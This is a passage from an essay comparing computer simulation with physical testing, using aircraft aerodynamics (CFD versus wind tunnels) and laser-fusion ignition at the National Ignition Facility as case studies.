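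The committee's reason was risk. Developing a major aircraft cost one or two billion dollars, enough that a bad design could bankrupt the company. Wind tunnel testing took only about 2 percent of that, so a designer who gave it up would save perhaps $20 million to $40 million but would have to trust a method with no track record.

The committee was right about testing. In 2010 Edward Kraft, of the US Air Force's main wind-tunnel centre, looked back at the debate in *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* He wrote that computing had exceeded many of Chapman's projections, yet the average number of tunnel hours spent on a new aircraft had kept growing for thirty years. Tunnels had also become at least four times as efficient over that period. If efficiency means data per hour, engineers were collecting more than four times as much data per aircraft as when Chapman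 gave his lecture.

Chapman's forecast about computers was therefore good, and his forecast about wind tunnels was poor. Much of the gap between them comes from turbulence.

### Why turbulence is expensive to compute

Air obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of a fluid. For air moving well below the speed of sound, they are

ρ(∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u) = −∇p + μ∇²u,  ∇·u = 0

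where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ρ the density and μ the viscosity, or stickiness, of the air. The term (u·∇)u describes the flow carrying its own momentum along. It causes large eddies to break up into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, until viscosity damps out the smallest. This tangle of eddies is turbulence.

The Reynolds number, Re = ρUL/μ, measures the momentum of a flow relative to its viscosity. Here ρ is the air's density, U is its speed, μ is its viscosity, and L is a length, such as the distance from the front of a wing to the back. A wing in a small laboratory tunnel might have a Reynolds number of half a million, and an airliner's wing in flight about 50 million. At higher Reynolds numbers, the smallest eddies are smaller relative to the wing.

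Most of the difficulty lies in the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the wing where the air's speed relative to the wing falls to zero at the surface. In cruising flight this layer stays attached to the wing. If the pilot raises the nose too far, the layer breaks away and leaves a broad region of swirling air behind it. Engineers call this separation, and when it spreads over enough of the wing, the aircraft stalls and loses lift.

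There are three main ways to compute a turbulent flow. One, direct numerical simulation, solves the Navier–Stokes equations on a grid fine enough to capture every eddy. It needs no turbulence model, so it's the closest thing in aerodynamics to a first-principles calculation.

Large-eddy simulation computes the big eddies and uses a simple formula for the effect of those too small for the grid. Near the wing's surface, however, the important eddies are tiny. The programmer can either use a very fine grid there or add a "wall model" that estimates the friction without computing the eddies that cause it.

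The cheapest and most common method averages the equations over time. The programmer splits the velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, u = ū + u′, and solves only for the mean. Because of the (u·∇)u term, the averages of products such as u′v′ do not disappear, where u′ and v′ are the fluctuations in two directions. They represent the momentum that the eddies carry, and the averaged equations do not determine them. One could derive further equations for these products, but those contain averages of three fluctuations, and so on without end. Programmers therefore stop the sequence with a turbulence model. A common choice treats the eddies as an extra viscosity:

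−ρ⟨u′v′⟩ = μₜ ∂ū/∂y

Here y is the distance from the surface and μₜ is a made-up "eddy viscosity" calculated with another formula. That formula contains constants that researchers have fitted to measurements of simple flows, such as air passing over a flat plate. This calibration works best for flows that resemble the ones used in the fit.

In a 1979 lecture, Chapman estimated how the number of grid points in a large-eddy simulation, N, grows with the Reynolds number, Re. He got N ∝ Re^1.8 if the grid resolves the eddies near the wall, and N ∝ Re^0.4 with a wall model. Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin recalculated both exponents in 2012, using better formulas for the boundary layer. For the first case they got 13/7, or about 1.86, a result they had already announced in a conference talk, *Grid-point requirement for large eddy simulation*.

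The exponent 13/7 follows from the friction on a smooth plate, which falls roughly as Re^(−1/7) relative to the force of the oncoming air. The size of the near-wall eddies depends on that friction and shrinks as Re^(−13/14) relative to the length of the plate. A grid has to cover the surface in two directions, so the number of points grows as the square of Re^(13/14), or Re^(13/7).

Chapman's figure for the wall-modelled case was much too low. Choi and Moin raised the exponent from 0.4 to 1 in a 2012 paper. Rezaieravesh, Liefvendahl and Fureby explain that Chapman had used the average thickness of the boundary layer over the whole surface. The layer is far thinner near the front edge of a wing, so the grid has to be finer there.

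For direct simulation, Choi and Moin gave an exponent of 37/14, about 2.64, which assumes the finest spacing throughout the boundary layer. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, instead let the spacing grow with the size of the smallest local eddies, which reduces the exponent to 2.05, according to their abstract.

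Suppose the Reynolds number rises a hundredfold, from the small laboratory wing to the airliner:

| Method | Exponent | Increase in grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation, uniform fine spacing | 2.64 | about 190,000 times |
| Direct simulation, spacing that follows the local eddies | 2.05 | about 12,600 times |
| Large-eddy simulation, resolved to the wall | 1.86 | about 5,200 times |
| Large-eddy simulation with a wall model | 1 | 100 times |
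| Averaged equations | none (roughly logarithmic) | about 1.4 times |

The last row assumes a grid of layers parallel to the surface, each 20 percent thicker than the one below. Making the first layer a hundred times thinner adds about 25 layers, so a stack of 60 becomes 85.

A finer grid needs more points and shorter time steps, so doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes about 16 times as much computing, as Kraft notes. Because of these computing requirements, industry relied on averaged equations in the decades after Chapman's lecture. These equations are the only approach whose computing needs hardly rise with the Reynolds number, but their answers depend on a fitted turbulence model.

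### What computing did change

Computing has largely taken over one important job, shaping an airliner's wing for cruise. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016), writing from Boeing in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, reported that designers there shape a wing by computer and then confirm it in the wind tunnel, and that "very few wings are tested". Boeing's supporters of supercomputing often say that the company tested 77 wings for the 767 around 1980 and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later.

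Designers had good reason to switch to optimisation programs, which can try many small changes to a wing automatically. In a wind tunnel, testing even a slight change of twist requires another model wing. A 1 percent difference in the ratio of lift to drag matters a great deal to an airline, so designers always have a reason to try another shape.

TRANAIR, one of Boeing's main programs for this work, treats most of the air as frictionless and adds a separate, simple calculation for the boundary layer, instead of solving even the averaged Navier–Stokes equations. This works surprisingly well in cruise, because the boundary layer is thin and stays attached. Much of the saving in wings came from this flow being easy to predict, and engineers choose to cruise in it because it also has low drag. Similarly, the chemists who widened the energy gap in their molecular tool picked a design that could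 tolerate errors in the calculation.

Testing fewer wings does not cut wind tunnel hours in proportion. Malik and Bushnell (2012), in *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D*, a NASA study with contributors from industry and universities, describe a 2004 survey of the industry by the research institute RAND. RAND credited CFD with helping to cut test hours by about 50 percent for jobs such as refining an airliner's cruise shape. But the cruise shape accounts for less than a fifth of the aerodynamic work on a large transport aircraft. If test hours are spread in proportion to the work, halving them for a fifth of it saves about 10 percent overall. By Amdahl's law, even eliminating them for that fifth would make testing as a whole only 1.25 times faster.

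The other four fifths include take-off, landing, sharp manoeuvres, engine failure, icing and recovery from upsets. Engineers need data for all of them to calculate the loads on the structure, write the flight-control software and build the pilots' simulator. Malik and Bushnell estimate that wind tunnels supply 500,000 to 1,000,000 data points per aircraft. Computer-controlled aircraft need more data than older types, so advances in computing both raised and reduced the demand for tunnel tests.

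This helps explain why Malik and Bushnell report that the Boeing 777 and 787 needed significantly less tunnel testing than earlier designs, partly because of CFD, while Kraft found no fall in testing hours. Kraft worked at a centre that tests many military aircraft, which fly more violent manoeuvres and rely heavily on automatic control.

NASA's Langley Research Center closed 22 wind tunnels between 1980 and 2012. Malik and Bushnell attribute the closures partly to CFD. They also cite the cost of maintaining facilities that sometimes dated from the 1930s, a decision to charge users for tunnel time, and a steep decline in the number of new aircraft. The closures alone don't show how much each cause contributed, so they are limited evidence for Chapman's forecast.

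### Stall and separated flow

Since 2001, aerodynamicists have held workshops in which many teams compute the flow around the same aircraft and compare their results with wind-tunnel measurements. The best of these tests are blind: teams submit their predictions before anyone has the measurements. A team that already has the measurements can try several turbulence models and grids and report only the closest result.

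Participants in the fourth drag prediction workshop, in 2009, made their predictions for a wing and body near cruise before NASA had tested the model. Most of the predictions agreed closely with one another and with NASA's later measurements from two wind tunnels, though a few were well off. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan take this as grounds for high confidence, but they still would not rely on CFD alone for drag, where a 1 percent error is serious.

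They contrast it with the second workshop on high-lift aircraft, whose wings have the flaps and slats extended for landing. Most teams again gave similar answers, but these overestimated the maximum lift and put the stall at too high an angle. Agreement between programs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they all use related turbulence models. Some researchers also found more than one solution to the equations for this aircraft.

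An aircraft's maximum lift determines how slowly it can fly, and so how much runway it needs. The error is in a dangerous direction because a designer who relied on these calculations would expect the aircraft to stay in the air at speeds where it would stall.

The same problem appears at high speed. Malik and Bushnell show a calculation for a four-engined transport pulling up at 2.5 times the force of gravity. The computed pressures are fairly close to the wind tunnel measurements near the body, where the air mostly stays attached, but the match gets worse towards the wing tip, where the flow has separated. Structural engineers need to know the pressures in such manoeuvres because those pressures determine how strong the wing must be.

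Large-eddy simulation has recently done better. In *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* (2021), Konrad Goc, Oriol Lehmkuhl and colleagues used it with a wall model to simulate a Japanese research model aircraft in its landing configuration. Their simulations came close to the measured maximum lift and followed the lift past the stall, and each run took less than a day. At the fourth high-lift workshop, in 2022, wall-modelled large-eddy simulations were also more reliable near maximum lift than the averaged equations.

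This is the strongest recent evidence for Chapman's view that more computing would solve the problem, though it came about thirty years later than he hoped and for a model that was easier to simulate than an airliner's wing. The Japanese model had a Reynolds number of about 2 million. An airliner's wing, at about 50 million, would need roughly 25 times as many grid points by the Choi and Moin formula. Goc and colleagues also found that they could reproduce one feature of the stalled flow only by including the tunnel walls and the support that held the model. A team that left these out might have blamed the turbulence model for a mismatch that came from simulating a different setup from the one tested.

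### Why engineers go on testing

Some of the reasons are practical. For one or two conditions, a calculation is cheaper than making a model and booking a tunnel. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan point out that the tunnel is cheaper when engineers need hundreds of conditions, because each further measurement costs little once the model is in place.

Kraft mentions solutions for a complete aircraft that each take nearly eight hours. At that rate, a million data points would take about 900 years if run one after another, or 11 months if a thousand solutions ran side by side. More computers should solve this part of the problem, since each data point is a separate calculation. But faster calculation would not make the points near the stall more accurate.

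Before running the calculation, an engineer also has to clean up the geometry and build a grid, which Spalart and Venkatakrishnan say often takes more effort than solving the equations. AI agents that operate flow solvers might do much of this work. An AI that thinks faster than people would have an obvious advantage here, and the gain would not depend on new physics.

Kraft's deeper objection is that manufacturers need tests to learn things that nobody uses a flow simulator to find out, such as whether an engine will restart at altitude, survive a bird strike or run reliably for hundreds of hours. Failures also tend to arise where two subsystems interact, for example when unsteady air shakes a part of the structure until it cracks. On average, flight tests of a new military aircraft reveal ten structural flaws that heavy use of simulation and a full programme of ground tests had both missed.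 A fix can cost as much as $1 billion and delay the aircraft by a year or more.

Those ten flaws count against wind tunnels as well as computers, since a tunnel is also an imperfect simulator. *Reflections on the Effectiveness of Applied Computational Aerodynamics* (Raj, 2024), by a retired Lockheed Martin director, lists the tunnel's faults: the model is too small, the walls and supports interfere, and the model bends differently from the real wing. CFD can avoid all of these, but Raj says engineers find tunnel data more credible because they know roughly how large the errors are.

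Most wind tunnels have changed little in decades, so engineers have been able to compare their results with many aircraft that later flew and learn what corrections to apply. CFD programs change from year to year, and experience with one version may not carry over to the next. A superintelligent AI programmer that rewrote the solver every day would make this problem worse unless it could prove each new version reliable in some other way.

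Malik and Bushnell describe how companies come to trust CFD in stages. A company first uses CFD to explore conditions where it expects problems, then to supplement wind-tunnel data, and then as the main source of data, with a few tunnel tests as an independent check. In the last stage, it stops using the tunnel. Cruise design had reached the third stage by 2012, but the contributors expected it to stay there for a long time because programme managers dread unknown risks and the final tests are an inexpensive safeguard. Racing-car teams and some military projects, which can accept more risk, had come closer to dropping the tunnel.

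This reluctance is partly institutional, and an AI company that cared less about risk could move faster. But according to Kraft, eliminating wind tunnels would save only a fraction of a percent of a programme's cost. He thinks engineers would gain far more by using simulation to plan better tests and interpret them sooner, which would save months to years of development time. In terms of the speed-up formula, he wants to raise *k* by improving the experiments rather than eliminating them.

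### NASA's goals for 2030

NASA commissioned the *CFD Vision 2030 Study* (2014), by Jeffrey Slotnick and colleagues, as a plan for closing the remaining gaps. It called for programs that could handle turbulent, separated flow, build their own grids and estimate their own errors. One of its proposed demonstrations was a large-eddy simulation of a complete aircraft, with engines running, across the whole range of conditions in which it can fly.

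Spalart and Venkatakrishnan wrote in 2016 that a true exaflop computer, one that performs a billion billion operations per second, was "not close". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier passed that speed in 2022. Progress in simulating the flow has been slower. The landing simulations by Goc and colleagues were an advance, but they covered a range of angles for one unpowered model, which is a small part of the flying conditions in the plan.

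Malik and Bushnell had already argued that CFD could mostly replace wind tunnels for flight conditions other than cruise after another twenty years of faster computers, but only if someone developed an accurate way to model complex turbulence. They wanted more wind-tunnel tests because researchers would need measurements of separated flow to build the turbulence models and gain confidence in them.

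A much better theorist might be able to do without those measurements, and this is more likely for turbulence than for most of the problems that worry sceptics. The governing equations are known, so a direct simulation of a small piece of flow can replace an experiment, and a theorist could use many such simulations to develop a turbulence model. Researchers already do this at low Reynolds numbers. Spalart, who co-invented one of the most widely used turbulence models, has low expectations of a breakthrough, but his forecast is about human researchers.

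Spalart and Venkatakrishnan also deny that unlimited computing power would make CFD a solved problem. Engineers could then simulate turbulence directly instead of modeling it, but they would still have to specify the wing's shape, its surface and the oncoming air. A wing bends under load, and its exact shape in flight is hard to know. The point at which smooth flow becomes turbulent can depend on roughness, insects stuck to the front edge and small disturbances in the air. Engineers can measure such things or design a wing that tolerates a range of them, but they can't get them from the Navier–Stokes equations.

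### Neural networks as fast simulators

The newest hope is the neural surrogate model, which is trained on the results of flow simulations. *AB-UPT* (2025), by Benedikt Alkin and colleagues, describes a network for car aerodynamics that trains on a single graphics processor in less than a day and then predicts the flow in seconds, for problems where a conventional grid can have 100 million cells. In October 2025 the chip maker NVIDIA advertised that graphics processors and neural networks together could speed up engineering by up to 500 times.

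A network that took one second per point could fill the database of a million points in less than 12 days on one machine. A designer could also use such a network to search far more shapes than Boeing's optimisation programs can examine today.

The size of a claimed speed-up depends on the comparison. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim, reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning had beaten a standard numerical method on equations for fluids and related problems. In 60 of them, or 79 percent, the standard method was a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim proposed that researchers compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and choose a standard method that is efficient for the problem.

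A hypothetical example shows how the first rule changes a result. A network might be a thousand times faster than a three-dimensional flow solver but somewhat less accurate. If the solver could match the network's accuracy on a grid four times coarser in each direction, it would run 256 times faster than before, because by Kraft's rule each doubling of the spacing cuts the work by a factor of 16. The network would then be only about four times faster than the solver, before counting the work of producing its training data.

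McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers tend to publish successes and leave out failures. Their review covers papers up to 2024 and mostly concerns networks that solve equations, so it doesn't show that the newer car and aircraft models are slow. An industrial user who needs to test thousands of similar shapes may well save a lot of computing time. But a published speedup of 500 or 1,000 times is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy, the hardware and the conventional program used for comparison.

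Accuracy outside the training data is a separate problem. *AirfRANS* (2022), by Florent Bonnet and colleagues, provides a public test of it, with 1,000 simulations of two-dimensional wing sections. In two of its tasks, the network trains on a middle range of Reynolds numbers or wing angles and must then predict flows outside it. Even within the training range, the networks that Bonnet and colleagues tried predicted lift much better than drag, because friction drag depends on a steep change of speed in a very thin layer at the surface. An error in that layer can be too small to see in a picture of the whole flow and still spoil the prediction of drag, which matters to airlines.

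A network trained on averaged equations would overestimate maximum lift, as the equations themselves do. Training on large-eddy simulations would help near the stall, but each example takes far more computation, so the network would have fewer of them in the region where the flow changes most abruptly.

Neural networks can beat conventional simulators when their training data draws on measurements. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast (2023) trained on about four decades of past weather, reconstructed from observations with the help of a physical model, and it outperformed the leading conventional forecast on about 90 percent of the quantities tested. Weather stations, balloons and satellites were already collecting those observations every day. Comparable measurements of a new aircraft near stall would mostly have to come from wind tunnels and test flights.

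## Laser fusion at the National Ignition Facility, where simulations predicted success too early

The physicists who design targets for laser fusion had far fewer measurements to work from than aircraft designers, because until 2009 nobody had a laser powerful enough to create the conditions they were simulating. That year the US government completed the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Livermore's simulation codes were among the most elaborate in any field, and they indicated that NIF could ignite fusion fuel within a few years, but it didn't do so until December 2022.

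### How the laser compresses the fuel

NIF's fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. A frozen layer of it lines the inside of a hollow capsule about two millimetres across, which hangs in a metal cylinder called a hohlraum. In a few billionths of a second, 192 laser beams enter through holes in the cylinder's ends and heat its inner wall, which gives off x-rays. The x-rays boil away the outside of the capsule's shell. As that material flies outward, the recoil drives the fuel and the rest of the shell inward at more than 300 kilometres per second. The capsule's radius shrinks by a factor of 35 to 45, and a hot spot forms at the centre, where fusion begins.

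Each reaction produces a neutron, which usually escapes, and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which can stop in the fuel and heat it. If this self-heating outpaces energy loss from the hot spot, the fuel gets hotter, reactions speed up, and the burn spreads into the surrounding fuel. Physicists call this ignition. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) defines ignition as a gain greater than one, which is easier to check. Gain is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. It does not count the electricity that runs the laser, which is more than a hundred times the energy in the beams.

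Ignition is hard to predict because it has a threshold. According to lecture slides from LLNL, self-heating has to multiply the yield by about 15 to 30 before the burn spreads, and the exact boundary is uncertain. Just below the threshold, a small error in the simulated pressure can produce a huge error in the simulated energy.

### The prediction and the shots

Designers once expected a laser of about one megajoule (MJ) to be enough for ignition, according to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022). One megajoule will bring about three litres of cold water to the boil. NIF's design energy was 1.8 MJ, which seemed to leave a margin. In 2005 the government asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises it, to assess a plan for ignition by 2010. Livermore later equipped the building for shots releasing up to 20 MJ.

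The National Ignition Campaign, which ran the first experiments, ended on 30 September 2012. Livermore's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* describes the campaign's goal as ignition by that date "if possible", and says the planners knew they did not fully understand the physics. The laboratory was less cautious about what would come next. In November 2010, according to Nuclear News (2013), it presented a programme for a demonstration power plant in the 2020s and a commercial one in the 2030s.

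The shot with the highest compression took place on 21 March 2012. Its laser energy was 1.5 MJ and its yield was 4.2 × 10¹⁴ neutrons, according to *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments* (Clark, Weber and colleagues, 2015). Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts, so the fusion energy was a little over one kilojoule, about a thousandth of the laser energy.

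David Crandall, an adviser at the Department of Energy, summarised the opinions of outside reviewers that summer in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012). He wrote that the best codes had predicted that the designs would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. The reviewers praised the laser and the measuring instruments, and blamed the failure on targets that did not behave as the codes had predicted. They also thought the codes were of limited use for choosing the next experiments.

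The campaign measured its progress with a score called the experimental ignition threshold factor. A score of 1 meant an even chance of producing more than 1 MJ, and the best shots reached about 0.1. The laboratory's own report, *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, Moses and colleagues, 2012), put the pressure in the hot spot at about 40 percent of the design value and the fuel's areal density at 85 percent. Areal density is the fuel's density times its thickness, and it determines how well the fuel traps alpha particles.

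The size of the gap depends on which simulation is compared with the shot. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that for the shot of 21 March 2012, a one-dimensional simulation, which assumes a perfectly round capsule, gave 125 times the measured yield. The best two-dimensional simulation published before 2015 gave 15 times the measured yield. Lindl and colleagues reported a gap of only a factor of three to five, but they had first adjusted their one-dimensional simulations to match the measured timing of the shocks and motion of the shell. The more measurements a team feeds into a simulation, the weaker its agreement with the shot is as evidence that the team can predict a new one.

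One reason for the errors, according to Lindl and colleagues, is that physicists had developed and tested the codes on earlier lasers, which had nearly a hundred times less energy than NIF. Their computers had become more than a thousand times more powerful in a decade, but more computing power could not show whether the codes were accurate under conditions that nobody had yet produced. The *Columbia* foam program had also not been tested under the conditions it was used to predict.

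### Why the simulations were wrong

A simulation can fail because the code leaves out a physical effect (missing physics), or because the equations are right but the grid is too coarse to show what they imply (unresolved physics). It can also fail because the programmer described the wrong object, such as a capsule without the scratch that the real one had (an unknown input). A bigger computer helps directly with unresolved physics, but it cannot reveal a scratch that nobody has measured.

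#### The tent and the fill tube

Two very thin sheets of plastic, known as the tent, held the capsule in place, and a tube about 10 micrometres wide supplied its fuel. Both disturbed the implosion. When a light fluid pushes on a heavy one, small ripples at the boundary between them grow into long fingers, an effect called the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. In the capsule, hot, low-density gas pushes on a dense shell, so a ripple left by the tent can grow until it punctures the shell and carries cold shell material into the hot spot.

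Physicists have understood this instability for decades, but the features were too small to simulate easily. The tent was 45 to 110 nanometres thick, and Clark and colleagues say that resolving it and the fill tube takes hundreds of millions of grid cells even in two dimensions. Their three-dimensional simulations needed about 400 million cells and a month on six thousand processors, and still could not resolve either feature. The simulations used a shallow groove in the capsule's surface in place of the tent.

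The team adjusted the shape of an earlier version of the groove to match x-ray images of the imploding shell. They took the later version from a detailed two-dimensional simulation of the tent. The later groove matched the images about as well, but it drove spikes into the hot spot that were three to four times as large. The team therefore could not determine from x-ray images of the shell in flight alone how much damage the tent did later.

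The problem was mostly unresolved physics, but someone also had to suspect that the tent, the thin membrane holding the fuel capsule in place, mattered. According to Osolin, later NIF experiments showed that its effect was larger than expected. With enough computer time, a very fast thinker might have examined every part of the target in 2009 and found the problem by calculation.

Crandall reports that mixing sharply reduced the yield once the shell went faster than about 300 kilometres per second; the design speed was 370. The designers had assumed that the x-rays could strip the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing became a problem, but in the experiments it began when 0.40 milligrams were left.

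#### Uneven x-rays

A capsule stays round only if the x-rays push equally hard from all sides. Measurements during the campaign suggested that more fuel was collecting at the poles than around the equator. Simulating the hohlraum and a finely detailed capsule together takes too much computing, so Clark and colleagues simulated the capsule alone and took the unevenness of the x-rays from a separate hohlraum simulation. The hohlraum code did not calculate the x-rays well, so they were an uncertain input to the capsule simulation.

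Physicists had no direct measurement of the x-rays at the capsule, so they estimated them from what came out of the hole where the laser went in, which shrinks during the shot. To make the capsule's simulated motion match the measurements, they multiplied the x-ray flux by a correction of up to 60 percent that varied with time. Just before the review in May 2012, a better equation of state for the plastic shell, the formula for how plastic responds to pressure and heat, reduced the correction to about 20 percent. Errors in the earlier equation had caused much of the apparent error in the x-rays.

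In general, a team calibrating a simulation can match the data by adjusting the wrong number, and will then get wrong answers for a different design. Clark and colleagues give another example from NIF. In some hohlraum simulations, researchers left out the tent and adjusted the balance between the laser beams until the hot spot had the measured shape. But the tent changes that shape, so the adjustment probably gave the simulated x-rays an unevenness that the real ones did not have.

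#### Laser light in plasma

The laser turns the gas in the hohlraum and some of the hohlraum's wall into plasma, a gas of charged particles. Crossing beams can pass energy to one another in the plasma, and some of the light bounces back out. Other processes produce fast electrons that heat the fuel too early. The National Research Council panel called the predictions' treatment of these effects "poorly validated" and possibly "very inadequate".

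The physics follows the familiar laws for light and charged particles, so in theory it could be calculated from first principles. But NIF's light has a wavelength of about a third of a micrometre, and the hohlraum is about a centimetre long. Following every wave and particle through the whole shot would have taken far more computing than anyone had, so the codes used simplified formulas or left some effects out. Lindl and colleagues list several improvements to the codes after experiments began in 2009, including a way for the hohlraum simulation itself to calculate the transfer of energy between beams.

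The design codes may also miss some physics by treating the fuel as a fluid, which becomes inaccurate at very high temperatures because some particles travel too far between collisions. In *Analysis of results from high-foot NIF ignition capsules*, Dittrich considers both this inaccuracy and jets from the fill tube as possible reasons why capsules fell short at higher laser power.

#### Flaws in the capsule

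A shot in August 2014 used the thinnest shell and highest laser power in its series, and produced fewer neutrons than expected. Clark and colleagues noted that the shell had visibly sagged near the fill tube, apparently because the ultraviolet lamp used to harden the glue on the tube had melted some of the plastic. They thought the sag might explain the poor result, in which case the shot was weak evidence about whether thin shells work.

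The sag was an unknown input. A better inspection would have revealed it in advance, but no amount of thought about fusion would have. Once somebody noticed it, a simulation could show how much harm it was likely to do.

Physicists cannot always tell these types of error apart. By 2015 the three-dimensional simulation of the March 2012 shot gave only 1.5 times the measured yield. Simulations of later shots also roughly agreed with the data, but they underestimated the temperature and overestimated the compression. Clark and colleagues could not say whether the remaining differences came from wrong physics or from incomplete knowledge of the target and the x-rays. Better measurements of the target or the x-rays would help settle the question.

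### From the failed campaign to ignition

The first big improvement came from giving up some compression. The "high foot" design strengthened the early part of the laser pulse. This heated the fuel more, which made it harder to compress, but it also made the shell more stable. According to Edwards (2014), the aim was an implosion that physicists understood and that "performed close to simulations". The capsule's radius shrank by a factor of about 35 instead of 45, and yields rose by up to ten times. The chemists who widened the energy gap in their molecular tool made a similar choice.

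Clark and colleagues say that the high-foot design grew out of simulations run during the failed campaign. The codes were therefore useful for working out which of two designs would be more stable, even though they were badly wrong about the yield. But two-dimensional simulations matched high-foot yields only at implosion speeds up to about 350 kilometres per second, and overestimated them by as much as ten times at higher speeds.

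Over the next several years, the teams put less gas in the hohlraum, which reduced the laser–plasma effects they could not calculate well. They switched from plastic shells to diamond, made the capsules larger, and eventually narrowed the fill tube to about two micrometres. On 8 August 2021 a shot released 1.35 MJ, about eight times the record from earlier that year. The fuel heated itself faster than it lost energy, which met the stricter physical test for ignition, but the gain was only 0.7.

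Livermore then made four attempts to repeat the shot, and the best produced about half as much energy. The laser and the design were nearly the same, but the capsules had more pits and voids in the diamond and more specks of tungsten, a metal added to shield the fuel from the highest-energy x-rays. Because the design was so close to the threshold, flaws too small to matter in most engineering reduced its yield by half or more.

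The designers made the shell thicker, to put more material between the flaws and the fuel, and raised the laser energy to 2.05 MJ to drive the extra weight. In the first test, in September 2022, the implosion was uneven and released 1.2 MJ. The team then changed the wavelengths of some beams slightly, which altered how much energy the beams exchanged in the plasma and made the implosion rounder. The next shot, on 5 December 2022, released 3.15 MJ.

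| Shot | Laser energy in (MJ) | Fusion energy out (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 1.5 | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| September 2013 | 1.8 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.92 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| September 2022 | 2.05 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

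NIF had reached ignition ten times by 1 October 2025, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*. By then, fusion energy had risen far more than laser energy, so nearly all the gain came from better designs and targets.

*Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a recent case where simulation found the problem. The tungsten used to sit in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations showed that these edges created sudden changes in density, which could encourage mixing. Livermore made capsules in which the amount of tungsten rises and falls gradually, and in two shots the neutron yield was up to 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot with the old design. One of the two, probably the record shot of April 2025, released 8.6 MJ.

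Designers can now also change the hohlraum and still get ignition. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) describes a summer 2025 shot, led by Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which the hohlraum had windows cut into its wall to let x-rays out. One of the designers had worried that the smallest loss of energy could prevent ignition, but the shot released 2.4 MJ.

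### Models trained on simulations and shots

NIF runs too few experiments to train a neural network from scratch, so Kelli Humbird and colleagues at Livermore used transfer learning. They trained a network on many simulations and then retrained part of it on the few real experiments. The network learned from the simulations how the yield depends on the design, and from the experiments how real results differ from simulated ones.

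*Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2018) took neural networks trained on simulations and retrained them on data from Omega, a smaller laser at the University of Rochester. The retrained networks predicted experiments better than the simulations did. *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021) extended the method to NIF and predicted several measured quantities in recent shots to within 10 percent. Those shots were fairly similar to the ones in the training data. A network of this kind has little basis for correcting a simulation of a target unlike any already tested.

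Rochester physicists used a simpler statistical correction to choose new designs for Omega. Varchas Gopalaswamy and colleagues reported in 2019 that it had helped them triple the yield. *Transfer learning driven design optimization for inertial confinement fusion* (2022) reported coming within 5 percent of the best possible yield in fewer than 20 simulated experiments, for a capsule design with only a few adjustable features. A second simulation stood in for the real laser, so the result shows how efficient the search could be if reality differed from the first simulation in a similarly orderly way.

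The best-known forecast from this work came before the December 2022 shot, when Brian Spears and colleagues at Livermore put the chance of ignition at more than 70 percent. They described the forecast in a 2025 *Science* paper, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*.

To get this number, they ran many simulations with different degrees of unevenness, mixing and other defects, and trained a surrogate model to fill in the cases between them. They then used Bayesian statistics to work out which combinations of defects would explain the measurements from earlier shots. From this, they estimated how much real shots of the same design vary. They applied the same variation to the new design and calculated how often it would ignite.

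The forecast therefore depended heavily on the August 2021 shot and the disappointing attempts to repeat it. The repeats showed the team how much worse a typical capsule performed than the unusually good one used in August. The forecast also assumed that the defects in the new capsules would resemble those in the old ones, and that a thicker shell would respond to them as the code calculated.

One success is weak evidence that 70 percent was the right probability, since it is also consistent with a forecast of 50 or 95 percent. Testing whether such forecasts are well calibrated would require comparing many of them, published before the shots, with the results. Still, the forecast was much better than those of the first campaign because it included a realistic estimate of what could go wrong.

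### Whether simulation misled the physicists or guided them

Simulation arguably misled people. Ignition came twelve years after the date in the 2005 plan, and the plans for power plants in the 2020s assumed that NIF would soon succeed. Confidence in the codes also affected the order of experiments. The campaign started with a high-compression design that left little room for error, although a more forgiving design was available by 2013 and immediately did better. A team that trusted its simulations less might have started with the more forgiving design.

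Trial and error alone would probably have failed. Moses (2012), in *The National Ignition Facility*, counts 234 fusion target shots up to November 2012, of which 42 had a layer of frozen fuel. That is about 20 layered shots a year. If a target has ten features that matter, such as shell thickness and pulse length, and each has three possible settings, there are 59,049 combinations. Testing them all at that rate would take about 3,000 years. Sensible experimenters would be more selective, but the yield alone would give them little idea of which feature to change, because most failures near a threshold look alike.

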